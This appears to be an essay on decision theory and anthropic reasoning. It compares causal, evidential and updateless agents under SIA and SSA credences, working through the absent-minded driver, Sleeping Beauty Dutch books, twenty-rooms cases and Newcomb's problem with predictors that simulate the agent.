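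Dai's driver is a counterexample because UDT 1.0 already gets the right answer. The driver's program receives the same input at both intersections, so it returns the same output at X and Y. UDT 1.0 compares what would happen under each output. If the program returned "continue", the driver would pass both intersections and get 2. If it returned "exit", he would get 1. An EDT agent also continues, because it treats its choice as evidence of what it does wherever it has the same observation. Only the causal agent treats its behaviour at the other intersection as fixed.

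Dai therefore ranked the theories by their power to coordinate, with UDT 1.0 first, EDT with SSA second, and CDT with SIA third. Demski accepted this, marked the equation as incorrect in the post, and put Dai's ranking beside it. In a later note at the top, he wrote that he no longer endorses the direction the post advocates, though he stands by most of its specific observations.

Both steps of the lower part of the ranking show up in an example from Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper. An agent may make two different observations. On the first it does Left with probability *l*, Right with probability *r*, and otherwise a third act. On the second it does Up with probability *u* and otherwise Down. Its expected utility is

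U = 5lru + r(1 − u)

If the agent always does the third act and always plans to go Up, it gets 0. This is stable for a causal agent, because the prize of 5 requires both a Left and a Right, and a single deviation can't supply both. An EDT agent would see that tossing a coin between Left and Right every time is better. But even an EDT agent would accept "always Right, always Down", which is worth 1. The best policy is to toss the coin and go Up, which is worth 1.25, but to get there from "always Right, always Down" the agent would have to change what it does on both observations together.

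UDT 1.0 can sometimes make such a joint change, if the agent can work out how its outputs for different inputs are related. The case where Dai first noticed UDT 1.0's limits shows why this isn't always enough. Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each sees its own number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

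When a UDT 1.0 agent sees the number 1, it has to estimate what it would do on seeing 2. The two situations are symmetric, so any argument for choosing A on seeing 1 seems to be an equally good argument for choosing A on seeing 2. Reasoning that makes the copies choose alike helps on Dai's road, but here they need to choose differently. A designer could give the agent a "mathematical intuition" that happens to give different answers for the two numbers, but then the designer would have done the coordinating. UDT 1.1 instead lists the four mappings from numbers to letters, finds that two of them pay, and breaks the tie with a rule such as alphabetical order. Both copies use the same list and the same rule, so they arrive at the same mapping, "A on 1, B on 2", and each chooses the letter assigned to its number.

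A causal agent has no reason to depart from that mapping or its reverse, but it also has no reason to depart from tossing a coin whichever number it gets, a policy worth only $5 to each copy. The table compares the theories on Dai's road and on LessWrong's choice between $10 and $20, which pays only if the agent would make the same choice on heads and tails.

| Theory | What the agent considers changing | Dai's road | $10 or $20 |
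|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | One act on one occasion | May always exit | May settle for $10 |
| EDT with SSA | Its act wherever it has this observation | Continues | May settle for $10 |
| UDT 1.0 | Its output for this input, and whatever it infers from that about its other outputs | Continues | May settle for $10 |
| UDT 1.1 | The whole mapping | Continues | Takes $20 |

### When each choice counts separately

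Conitzer argues that these failures aren't evidence against SIA, using a case where halfers and thirders agree on what Beauty should believe. She wakes on three days, with no coin toss, and both sides say she should give each day a credence of 1/3. Each time she wakes, she presses Left or Right. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice, and $100 if all three times.

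Conitzer assumes that Beauty expects to have done the same thing on the other two days. Pressing Right now raises her prize from $200 to $300 if she presses Left on both of those days, and from nothing to $100 if she presses Right on both. She therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, when she could have had $200 by always pressing Left. Pressing Right with a probability of about 0.15 is better still, with an expected prize of about $221. This ex ante optimal policy passes the causal test, as the theorem requires, but so does the worse policy of always pressing Right.

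Conitzer built the example in reply to the philosopher James Shaw, who had described a game in which a causal thirder earns $200 but could have averaged $250, and had counted this against thirding. Conitzer argues that poor coordination can produce the same result even when there is nothing wrong with the player's beliefs. He also describes a variant in which Beauty has a 99% chance of being in the three-day game and a 1% chance of being in a game that pays $100 for each press of Left. If she mistakenly swaps the two probabilities, she presses Left and earns more than if she had them right.

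In some problems there is nothing to coordinate. Conitzer calls a game additive if it meets two conditions:

- Beauty's acts don't affect how often she wakes later or what she knows when she does.
- The difference that an act makes to her payoff is the same whatever she does at her other wakings.

He proves that a causal thirder always achieves the highest ex ante payoff in such a game. The total payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each waking, and SIA weights each waking in proportion to its probability of happening. So if Beauty does what seems best on a given observation, she maximises that observation's contribution to the total.

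A causal halfer may do worse than a thirder. Suppose Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails. Pressing Left pays 3 at a heads waking, and pressing Right pays 2 at each tails waking. A halfer values Left at 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 and Right at 1/2 × 2 = 1, so she presses Left and averages 1.5 per experiment. A thirder values Left at 1/3 × 3 = 1 and Right at 2/3 × 2 = 4/3, so she presses Right and averages 2.

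The expected payoff in this game is 1.5 + 0.5q, where q is the probability of pressing Right. Raising q always raises the payoff, so the only stable policy is q = 1. In any additive game, expected utility is linear in the policy's probabilities, so the ε² term that misled Dai's driver is absent and no suboptimal policy can be stable. Counterfactual mugging with a simulated agent has the same property, so paying is the only policy that passes the test there.

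Dai's road fails Conitzer's first condition, because continuing at X creates a second decision at Y. The three-day game fails the second condition. Conitzer suspects it would be hard to relax the first condition even slightly. If an act could change what Beauty knows later, it might be valuable because it helps her make a later choice. One could then recreate the three-day game from such effects, even if the direct payoffs still added up. Conitzer's result, like the tickets Beauty could buy, supports pairing SIA with CDT but doesn't settle what she should believe.

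### How hard the policies are to find

Finding a policy that passes the causal test is, as far as anyone knows, much easier than finding the best one. The best policy must globally maximise the polynomial that gives ex ante utility, while a CDT+SIA policy only has to meet the first-order conditions. Tewolde and colleagues also show how to build a decision problem to match any polynomial whose variables are grouped into probability distributions. Chance picks one of the polynomial's terms, and the agent then makes one choice for each factor in it. A general method for finding ex ante optimal policies would therefore also maximise any polynomial of this kind.

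That task is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check, like a completed sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

One proof by Tewolde and colleagues uses a standard problem about logical formulas. A formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. In the proof's decision problem, chance picks a clause at random, and the agent must give values for its three variables, one at a time. The agent sees only the name of the current variable and remembers nothing. It gets 1 if its answers satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise.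 A policy can guarantee a payoff of 1 only if the formula has a satisfying assignment, so anyone who could quickly find the best policy could also quickly decide whether such an assignment exists. In this problem, the agent never has the same observation twice in one history, so the difficulty doesn't depend on repeated choices like the driver's.

Finding a CDT+SIA policy is instead CLS-complete, which means that it belongs to the class CLS ("continuous local search") and is as hard as any problem in that class. In a CLS problem, one moves through a continuous space by a rule that always leads uphill, until the rule yields no further improvement. A stopping point always exists, but reaching it may take a very large number of steps. A CLS problem can't be NP-hard unless some widely held assumptions in complexity theory are false.

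The difference is greater if an approximate answer is enough. Finding a stable policy to very high precision is CLS-complete, but Tewolde and colleagues (2024) show that, for more modest precision, one can find a nearly stable policy in polynomial time. Approximating the best policy is still hard. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, it is NP-hard even to tell whether some policy reaches a given target or every policy misses it by at least a tenth.

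The 2023 proof that the problem belongs to CLS covered only decision problems where one can easily show that the expected number of times the agent makes each observation is either zero or not too small. SIA credences divide by this number, so when it is tiny, small errors in the policy can become large errors in the causal values. The 2024 paper avoids this by measuring the gain from a deviation as expected at the start, so rare observations count for little.

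The search for policies that satisfy an EDT agent with SSA is probably intermediate in difficulty. For problems with a fixed limit on the acts available at each observation, the 2024 paper places this search in a class that contains CLS and is thought to be larger. The order of difficulty would then match Dai's order of power to coordinate.

Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. This is a weak argument for CDT, because the search is easier only in that more policies pass the causal test, including some very bad ones. On Dai's road, an agent that adjusts its policy step by step will reach "always continue" if it starts with p above 1/4 and "always exit" if it starts below. A UDT agent that can't find the best policy could also adjust its policy this way and accept whatever it reached.

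### Choosing among stable policies

One could add a rule for choosing among the stable policies. Choosing the one with the highest ex ante utility always gives a policy that UDT 1.1 would recommend, because the theorem guarantees that the best policy is stable. But the causal test then plays no part in the selection, since ranking all policies by ex ante utility would give the same result. The rule also makes the problem computationally hard again. Tewolde and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any CDT+SIA policy reaches a given ex ante utility, since this is equivalent to deciding whether any policy does.

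A rule that relies on what the agent expects now, instead of what it expected at the start, can fail. For example, the driver could choose the stable policy that gives him the highest expected payoff, as calculated at an intersection. This rule gives the right answer on Dai's road but fails if the road is changed slightly. Suppose a coin decides which road he is on. On heads, there is one intersection and his payoff is 0 whatever he does. On tails, there are two intersections, where exiting at the first gives 10, exiting at the second gives 0 and continuing past both gives 9. All three intersections look the same.

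"Always exit" and "always continue" are both stable. From the bar, they are worth 5 and 4.5 respectively. At an intersection, a driver who always exits has a credence of 1/2 in tails and expects 5. A driver who always continues has a credence of 2/3 in tails, because he reaches two intersections on the tails road instead of one, and he expects 6. The rule therefore selects "always continue", the worse policy. Continuing only adds an occasion on which he can find himself on the better road, without making tails any more likely.

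This rule also isn't really causal. Comparing whole policies treats the acts at every intersection as a single choice, which is part of UDT but not of CDT. An agent might have reasons to resist the comparison, as critics of UDT argue with the Bomb case, in which the best policy requires the agent to take a box that it can see contains a bomb.

A causal agent can select the best policy by its own standards in one setting, where it can plan beforehand. If the driver sits in a bar before the trip, and his decision there will cause him to act accordingly at both intersections, then choosing a policy is an act with ordinary causal effects. On Dai's road he chooses "always continue". When he later reaches an intersection, he expects to follow that plan at the other one as well, so he has no reason to abandon it. Planning selects the policy, and the causal test explains why he keeps to it. But the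 two copies with their numbers may never have had a chance to plan, and a predictor may have scanned the agent before it thought about the problem. Even in these cases, a UDT agent chooses as if it had planned beforehand.

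## The evidential counterpart and the danger of counting twice

An EDT agent keeps going on Dai's road because it in effect chooses for every instance of itself that has the same observation. SIA suits a causal agent, but an evidential agent needs different beliefs about where it is, because SIA makes it give too much weight to histories in which it acts often.

### Where the number of instances enters

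Suppose Beauty gets the same offer at every waking, and accepting it once changes her payoff by X(h) in history h. If h contains n(h) wakings, a policy of always accepting is worth

Σ P(h) · n(h) · X(h)

as judged beforehand. A causal agent considers one waking at a time, so she puts the effect of accepting at X(h). SIA makes her credence in h proportional to P(h) · n(h), which supplies the missing factor. An evidential agent expects that if she accepts now, she accepts at every waking, so she puts the effect at n(h) · X(h). The number of wakings is then already in the calculation, and SSA keeps it out of her credences.

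Briggs's result about causal thirders and evidential halfers rests on this match. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) writes that, from a causal thirder's point of view, the evidential halfer makes one mistake about effects and another about probabilities, and the two happen to cancel. The ticket that pays $1 on tails, which breaks even at about $0.67, shows what happens when the mistakes don't cancel.

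| Beauty's theories | How often n(h) enters | The most she will pay |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SSA | Never | $0.50 |
| CDT with SIA | Once | $0.67 |
| EDT with SSA | Once | $0.67 |
| EDT with SIA | Twice | $0.80 |

A bookmaker can exploit both mismatched pairs with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock built one for causal halfers in 2004. On Sunday Beauty bets $15 on tails at even odds, and at each waking she bets $10 on heads at even odds. These bets all look fair to her, so a small sweetener would make her accept them. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10, and if it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she loses $5 either way. An evidential halfer would refuse the waking bet because she counts it as winning $10 on heads or losing $20 on tails.

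Evidential thirders are vulnerable to Briggs's Dutch book. In a version with round numbers, the Sunday bet wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, and each waking bet loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. When Beauty wakes, she counts the $6 twice and values the bet at ⅔ × $12 − ⅓ × $19, or about $1.67. She accepts, and ends up $2 poorer however the coin lands.

Each Dutch book works against a combination of two theories, so one can respond by giving up either. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer credence of 1/2 and argues that CDT is the wrong decision theory for Beauty. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) uses a generalised version of the problem to present a Dutch book against causal agents who use SIA. Together with Hitchcock's, it would make causal agents exploitable whether they were halfers or thirders. But if the assumptions of Piccione and Rubinstein's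 theorem hold, and Beauty is free to refuse every bet, her ex ante optimal policy can't have a negative expected value, and a causal thirder who follows it has no reason to deviate. She would suffer a sure loss only if she were following a worse policy.

### EDT with SSA for a single observation

Oesterheld showed that the match between EDT and SSA goes beyond bets and holds in any memoryless Cartesian environment. Take a policy π and an observation *o*, and let πₐ be the policy that does *a* whenever the agent sees *o* and otherwise follows π. (Here *a* may be a random mixture of acts.) Let #(o, h) be the number of times the agent sees *o* in history h. For each of those instances, the SSA credence in being that instance is

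P(h | πₐ) / [P(o | πₐ) · #(o, h)]

where P(o | πₐ) is the probability of seeing *o* at least once. To evaluate *a*, an EDT agent multiplies each of these credences by the utility of the whole history and adds up the results. A history contributes #(o, h) equal terms, so the count cancels:

EDT value of *a* = [1 / P(o | πₐ)] × Σ P(h | πₐ) · U(h)

with the sum over the histories that contain *o*. What the agent would do on seeing *o* can't affect whether it ever sees *o*, so the factor in front is the same for every *a*. The histories that don't contain *o* also contribute the same amount to ex ante utility whatever *a* is. An EDT agent with SSA credences therefore ranks its acts exactly as ex ante utility ranks the policies πₐ.

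Every trip by the absent-minded driver includes an intersection, so the EDT value of continuing with probability p is 4p − 3p², and he picks p = 2/3. With SIA, he would underestimate the chance of exiting at X. If p is 2/3, a third of his trips end at X, but SIA gives those trips a weight of only 1/5 because they contain one intersection instead of two. He would therefore choose a p of about 0.53, which lowers his expected payoff, calculated at the bar, from 1.33 to 1.28.

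If the agent can make several observations, the derivation compares only policies that differ in their response to one of them. This is why an EDT agent could settle for "always Right, always Down" in Tewolde and colleagues' example.

Dai objected that much of the calculation is unnecessary. It divides the probability of a history among the instances in it and then adds the shares back together, so the self-locating beliefs don't affect the result. It also discards the histories that don't contain *o*, which makes no difference as long as the rest of the policy stays fixed. But if the agent's choice at *o* is evidence of its choices elsewhere, discarding them may do harm, because the agent then ignores the downsides of those other choices. Dai thought that an agent that kept all the histories and had realistic beliefs about its other choices would be close to UDT 1.0. Oesterheld agreed that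 the extra steps are mathematically unnecessary. He included them because decision theorists usually assume that an EDT agent has beliefs about where it is.

### Twenty rooms

Yudkowsky published a case in 2009 in which an evidential agent counts twice. An experimenter makes twenty copies of an agent and tosses a coin. (Yudkowsky used an unknown digit of pi, but a coin gives the same numbers.) On heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. On tails, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red. The experimenter asks everyone in a green room whether he should pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. He goes ahead only if they all say yes. The copies care about their combined winnings.

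An agent that wakes in a green room and follows SIA has a credence of 90% in heads. If everyone agrees, the copies gain $18 − $6 = $12 on heads and lose $54 − $2 = $52 on tails. An EDT agent expects the others in green rooms to answer as it does, so it values "yes" at

0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60

and agrees. Before the experiment, the same policy is worth

0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20

SSA avoids the reversal. Somebody wakes in a green room whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the agent keeps its credence in heads at 50% and refuses.

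Yudkowsky took the reversal as an argument that agents able to redesign themselves would stop updating on where they find themselves. A commenter, Psy-Kosh, replied that the case doesn't need copies. In his version, twenty people each draw a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green and 2 red or the reverse, and everyone who draws green is questioned. It would be odd to deny that someone who draws green should be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green, so the fault must lie in combining that credence with a choice on behalf of everyone who drew green.

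For a causal agent, the verdict depends on how the experimenter turns the answers into a decision. Suppose that he picks one green room at random and does what its occupant says. A copy in a green room then has a 1/18 chance of deciding the matter on heads and a 1/2 chance on tails, so "yes" is worth

0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = $0.60 − $2.60 = −$2

and the causal agent refuses, although its credence in heads is 90%. On average ten copies see green, and ten times −$2 is the ex ante figure of −$20. Nick Bostrom had suggested to Yudkowsky that the agent might divide responsibility for the outcome in this way, an idea that Yudkowsky found distasteful. With a random pick, the agent's share of responsibility is just the probability that its answer takes effect, and CDT counts that anyway.

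Yudkowsky's own rule requires unanimity, so there is nothing to divide. If a causal agent expects all the others to say yes, its answer determines whether the deal goes ahead, and it values "yes" at $5.60, as the evidential agent does. If it expects the others to refuse, its answer changes nothing. "Always yes" and "always no" are therefore both stable. When each copy says yes with probability p, the expected payoff is 6p¹⁸ − 26p² dollars, which is 0 at p = 0 and −20 at p = 1. Lowering p slightly from 1 makes the result worse, because the chance that all 18 copies agree falls much faster than the chance that 2 do. So "always yes" is another poor policy that passes the causal test.

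SSA has a drawback too, as a case from the AI researcher Paul Christiano shows. An agent thinks a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that it is. The universe is so large that many copies of the agent face the same bet, which wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. For every hundred copies, 99 see "true" if the statement is true and one does if it is false. An EDT agent that updates to 99%, then counts the copies that bet along with it, expects to gain 0.99 × $99 − 0.01 × $1,000, or about $88 per hundred copies. Without the update, it expects to lose about $450. But to refuse the bet on SSA grounds, the agent has to stay at 50% after reading the calculator, since some copy sees "true" either way. That is a strange belief to hold after reading a reliable calculator, even if it works well as a step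 towards a decision. Christiano concludes that an EDT agent shouldn't update before it calculates expected utility, and that talk of updating only describes what happens within the calculation.

### White, black and grey

Conitzer's Dutch book works against evidential agents even if they are halfers. In this version of the problem, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and forgets Monday's waking before Tuesday's. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. She knows this setup, and sees the colour of her room when she wakes.

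On Sunday, a bookmaker offers her a bet that wins $22 if the second coin lands on "grey" and loses $20 if it lands on "opposite". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another that wins $9 on "opposite" and loses $24 on "grey". If she accepts every bet, she loses $2 whether the coin lands on "grey" ($22 − $24 = −$2) or "opposite" (−$20 + $9 + $9 = −$2).

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three of the four equally likely histories contain exactly one white room, and the fourth contains none, so halfers and thirders agree that "opposite" has a probability of 2/3. A causal agent values the bet at ⅔ × $9 − ⅓ × $24 = −$2 and declines. An evidential agent notices that black rooms pose the same problem, and infers that if she accepts in a white room, she would also accept in a black one. She values the bet at ⅔ × $18 − ⅓ × $24 = $4 and accepts, so the Dutch book works against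 her.

The white walls rule out the history in which Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, the only one in which accepting in a black room leads to a loss. Her mistake is therefore to count the gains from accepting in a black room but not the losses. Oesterheld's derivation doesn't apply, because it assumes that an agent's choice on one observation is no evidence about its choices on others.

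Conitzer thinks an evidential agent could not insist on that assumption, because if we see someone being kind to a person on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right as well. He also gives a version without memory loss, in which two women share an account and each bet in rooms of one colour. The bookmaker needs no information that Beauty lacks, and she can know his whole strategy in advance.

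Oesterheld suggested a repair, which he had developed for other reasons: the agent should identify with everything that is perfectly correlated with it. Beauty would then count herself as possibly being in any white or black room. All four histories contain at least one such room, so SSA leaves the probability of "opposite" at 1/2, and the bet has an expected value of ½ × $18 − ½ × $24 = −$3. She declines, but only because her beliefs leave out the room colour she can see. The repair is also fragile because it requires perfect correlation. Conitzer notes that his Dutch book still works if Beauty is only 99% confident that she would make the same choice in both rooms.

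### What the copies care about

All these calculations assume some view of what one copy's winnings are worth to another. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, makes that view do the work that self-locating credences usually do. He starts from three principles:

- An agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its future self will have forgotten the commitment or will want something else.
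- The way a problem arose is irrelevant if the agents, options, probabilities and utilities are the same.
- Two problems call for the same choice if the copies can reach the same joint decisions, with the same utility for each copy.

The last of these treats the copies' choices as linked, so a causal agent might reject it, but Armstrong needs it only for selfish agents.

Armstrong applies the principles to a coupon that pays £1 on tails, offered at each waking for £x. A Beauty who cares about some cause, or about the total welfare of her copies, counts both purchases on tails, while one who cares about their average welfare doesn't. For selfishness, he considers a variant with two possible copies, in which heads creates one of them at random and tails creates both. A "physically" selfish copy is indifferent to a heads world that contains only the other copy, while a "psychologically" selfish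 copy regards whoever exists after heads as herself.

| What Beauty values | Expected value of buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| A cause, or her copies' total welfare | ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x | £2/3 |
| Her copies' average welfare | ½(1 − x) − ½x | £1/2 |
| Herself, physically | ½(1 − x) − ¼x | £2/3 |
| Herself, psychologically | ½(1 − x) − ½x | £1/2 |

A price of £1/2 therefore doesn't show that Beauty is a halfer. A causal thirder who cares about average welfare would also pay at most £1/2, since a purchase on tails raises the average by only half of what the buyer gains. If the average includes other people, the price rises to £4/7 with one outsider and approaches £2/3 as the population grows. Armstrong compares this with a familiar problem for broader versions of SSA, in which credences depend on whom one includes in the reference class.

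Armstrong extends the theory to agents who aren't identical by introducing self-confirming linkings. A linking restricts the joint decisions that two agents can reach, and is self-confirming if their believing it makes it true. For twins in a prisoner's dilemma, "We will choose alike" is self-confirming, but "We will choose differently" isn't, since both would reason from it to the same act. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the coin. Armstrong presents this as the anthropic version of UDT and FDT. He leaves open how agents with different interests should divide the gains, and claims only that the theory brings certain benefits, not that rationality requires it.

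Dai had made a similar argument in *torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher*. The philosopher, a character of Bostrom's, tells physicists not to bother with an experiment to decide between two theories, because SIA makes the one that implies a trillion times as many observers almost certain. Dai supposes that the experiment costs a dollar, and that skipping it will lead to someone's death if the smaller universe is the real one. A UDT agent leaves both theories at 50%, but its algorithm runs a trillion times as often in the larger universe. Skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills. Dai concluded that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems", since whether that trade is acceptable is a moral question.

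One can read updating in the same way. An agent that gives zero probability to the histories its observation excludes acts just like one that keeps their probabilities but no longer cares what happens in them. One of Dai's commenters accepted this, saying that he didn't care about worlds other than his own and might as well have updated. Dai answered that someone who expects to face counterfactual mugging would want his later self to care. An agent could also care only a little less about the other branch, in which case it would still pay Omega $100 for a chance at $10,000 but would refuse if the prize were $101. *sudt a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics* defends updateless choice, but its writer concedes in the discussion that the argument still has to deal with this reading of updating.

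### Losses judged in advance

Anthony DiGiovanni defends EDT with SIA, the pairing that Briggs's book exploits, in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, before she has anything to update on, she commits to taking only the Sunday bet, because the two bets together lose money on either result. If she can't commit, she later wakes with a credence of 2/3 in tails and good evidence that she chooses the same way at every waking. The second bet then looks favourable whether or not she took the first. DiGiovanni sees no reason why she should choose as if it were still Sunday. He thinks the sure loss counts against her only if one already holds that people should follow the plan that was best in advance.

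He is right that the Dutch book needs this premise, but so does any argument for pairing SIA with CDT on the grounds that the pair agrees with the ex ante optimal policy. The premise is more natural for some agents than for others. Tewolde and colleagues adopt it for AI systems and teams, which they think should judge an act by its effect on ex ante expected utility.

*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* contains a similar defence of causal agents, who lose $5 in a game where evidential agents gain $5 on average. Each causal agent is paired with another causal agent, and with that partner she would have expected to lose $15 if she had chosen differently. Her loss therefore doesn't show that she chose badly.

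DiGiovanni adds that the ex ante standard doesn't consistently favour SSA, even for an EDT agent. Besides Conitzer's Dutch book, he gives an example with ten people in a room. On heads, one of them at random gets a red jacket, and on tails they all do. Each person in red may take a bet that wins, say, $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. An agent in a red jacket who uses SSA has a credence of 1/2 in heads. If she cares only about her own money, she values the bet at ½ × $5 − ½ × $1 = $2 and accepts. Before the toss, however, the plan to accept was worth ½ × 1/10 × $5 − ½ × $1 = −$0.25 to her. SSA leaves the number of jackets out of her credences, and because she is selfish, it doesn't enter her payoffs either.

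DiGiovanni also finds it bizarre that someone's credence in heads should depend on her decision theory or her values. If EDT calls for SSA and CDT calls for SIA, someone unsure which decision theory is correct would have to adjust her credence to reflect that uncertainty, and she might have to adjust it again if she stopped caring about her copies. He holds that SIA has independent support from principles about how likely one was to exist.

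Dai replied that agents who can modify themselves will often choose to become updateless, so most agents would eventually stop updating. He found it odd that the correct way to form beliefs should be one that hardly anyone used. DiGiovanni answered that those agents would be bound by their earlier selves' choices, but that he is not.

A lottery poses a harder problem for pairing EDT with SIA. An agent wants to give as much as possible to charity. It can donate $10 now, or spend the $10 on a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 for the charity. It can also cheaply make copies of itself in its present state of mind, and it considers buying the ticket and making 1,000 copies if it wins. Conditional on that policy, the SIA probability that the ticket wins is (0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99), or 91%. An EDT agent therefore expects the policy to raise $91 and buys the ticket, although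 the ticket's expected value is only $1. Committing in advance doesn't help, since the copies share the state of mind in which the agent makes the commitment. A causal agent with SIA credences doesn't buy the ticket, because making copies after a win doesn't cause the win. DiGiovanni regards cases of this type as counterintuitive, but no worse for EDT than the smoking lesion.

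## Predictors that simulate the agent

Beauty and the absent-minded driver know that they may face their choice more than once, but in Newcomb's problem the agent seems to choose only once. The agent sees a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and has otherwise left it empty.

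An EDT agent one-boxes, because one-boxing is good evidence that the million is there. A UDT agent does the same, because one-boxing is the better policy. A CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can change what is in the opaque box, and that taking both gets it $1,000 more either way. Robert Nozick, who introduced the problem in print in 1969, strengthened this argument by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and would advise taking both whatever he saw.

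### The choice inside the prediction

The argument for two-boxing assumes that the agent chooses after the predictor has finished. The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, challenged this assumption by asking how the predictor could be so accurate. Almost any memory or inclination might affect a person's choice, so he thought the predictor would have to measure the person's brain and simulate their thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, someone looking at the boxes can't tell whether they are the original or the simulation. Neal had written a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, but the journal *Mind* rejected it.

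The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached the same solution independently in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He argued that people could base their choice on anything they liked, such as whether the words in some childhood memory have an odd number of letters, so anyone who can reliably predict the choice must be able to predict everything else about the person. He concluded that the predictor must be running a copy of the person. He returned to the idea in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), pointing out that a simulated person's decision affects the predictor "in an ordinary, causal way".

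Philosophers had already discussed prediction by simulation without drawing this conclusion. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) quotes a 1979 passage in which David Lewis imagines someone predicting his choice by making a replica of him and watching what it does, but doesn't ask how he would know that he isn't the replica.

The prediction thus contains a choice of its own. In a memoryless Cartesian environment, the simulation chooses first and determines what goes into the opaque box, then the real agent chooses. Both have the same observation. If the simulation wants the real agent to have the money, the payoffs are as Neal sets them out:

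| The agent is | The other instance | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | One-boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| Real | Two-boxes | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Simulated | One-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Simulated | Two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Each of the two choices happens exactly once, so the agent has a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation. One-boxing is therefore worth

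½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

more to a causal agent than two-boxing. Judged in advance, a policy of one-boxing is worth $999,000 more than a policy of two-boxing. The causal figure is half of this because the agent faces the choice twice and considers changing only one of its answers. The gain from one-boxing doesn't depend on what the other instance does, so there is nothing to coordinate, and one-boxing is the only stable policy.

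The argument from Nozick's friend gives little support to two-boxing when the predictor simulates the agent. If the agent is a simulation, the friend may not be there. Neal argued in 2006 that a friend who is there and understands the situation will recommend taking only the opaque box.

### A predictor that sometimes guesses

Cooper and colleagues use a fair coin to model a predictor that is right 75% of the time. On heads, the predictor ignores the agent and fills the opaque box with probability ½. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if and only if the simulation one-boxes. A one-boxer then finds the box full with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75, and a two-boxer with probability 0.25. In advance, the expected payoff is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing.

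The agent now chooses once on heads and twice on tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. The simulation makes one of the two choices on tails, so the agent's credence that it is simulated is 1/3 with SIA and 1/4 with SSA.

Either credence is easily high enough to make a causal agent one-box when the prize is a million dollars, but the two rules can lead to different choices if the prize is smaller. Let the opaque box hold M dollars when it is full.

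- In advance, one-boxing is worth 0.75M and two-boxing 0.25M + 1,000, so one-boxing is better if M is above 2,000.
- A causal agent with SIA compares a gain of ⅓ × M with a loss of ⅔ × 1,000, so it also one-boxes if M is above 2,000.
- A causal agent with SSA compares a gain of ¼ × M with a loss of ¾ × 1,000, so it one-boxes only if M is above 3,000.

If M = 2,500, one-boxing is worth $1,875 in advance and two-boxing $1,625, a difference of $250. The thirder values one-boxing at about $167 more than two-boxing each time it chooses, and it expects to choose 1.5 times, which also gives a difference of $250. The halfer values one-boxing at $625 − $750 = −$125 relative to two-boxing, so it takes both boxes and earns $250 less on average than if it had one-boxed.

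An evidential agent needs SSA here, for the same reason as in the betting cases. With SIA, its credence in tails is 2/3, so it assigns probability 5/6 to the box being full if it one-boxes and 1/6 if it two-boxes. It would therefore one-box for any M above 1,500, although two-boxing is the better policy for M up to 2,000.

The same method works for any accuracy α between 1/2 and 1 if the predictor simulates the agent with probability 2α − 1 and guesses otherwise. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which tests a learning algorithm on Newcomb's problem, uses this mixture of copying and guessing for its predictor. The paper treats the predictor as reading the agent's policy, and says that a causal agent would two-box. But if the predictor learns the policy by running the agent, a causal agent with SIA one-boxes whenever (2α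 − 1)M is above 1,000, which is also when one-boxing is the better policy in advance. When M is a million, this only requires an accuracy above 50.05%.

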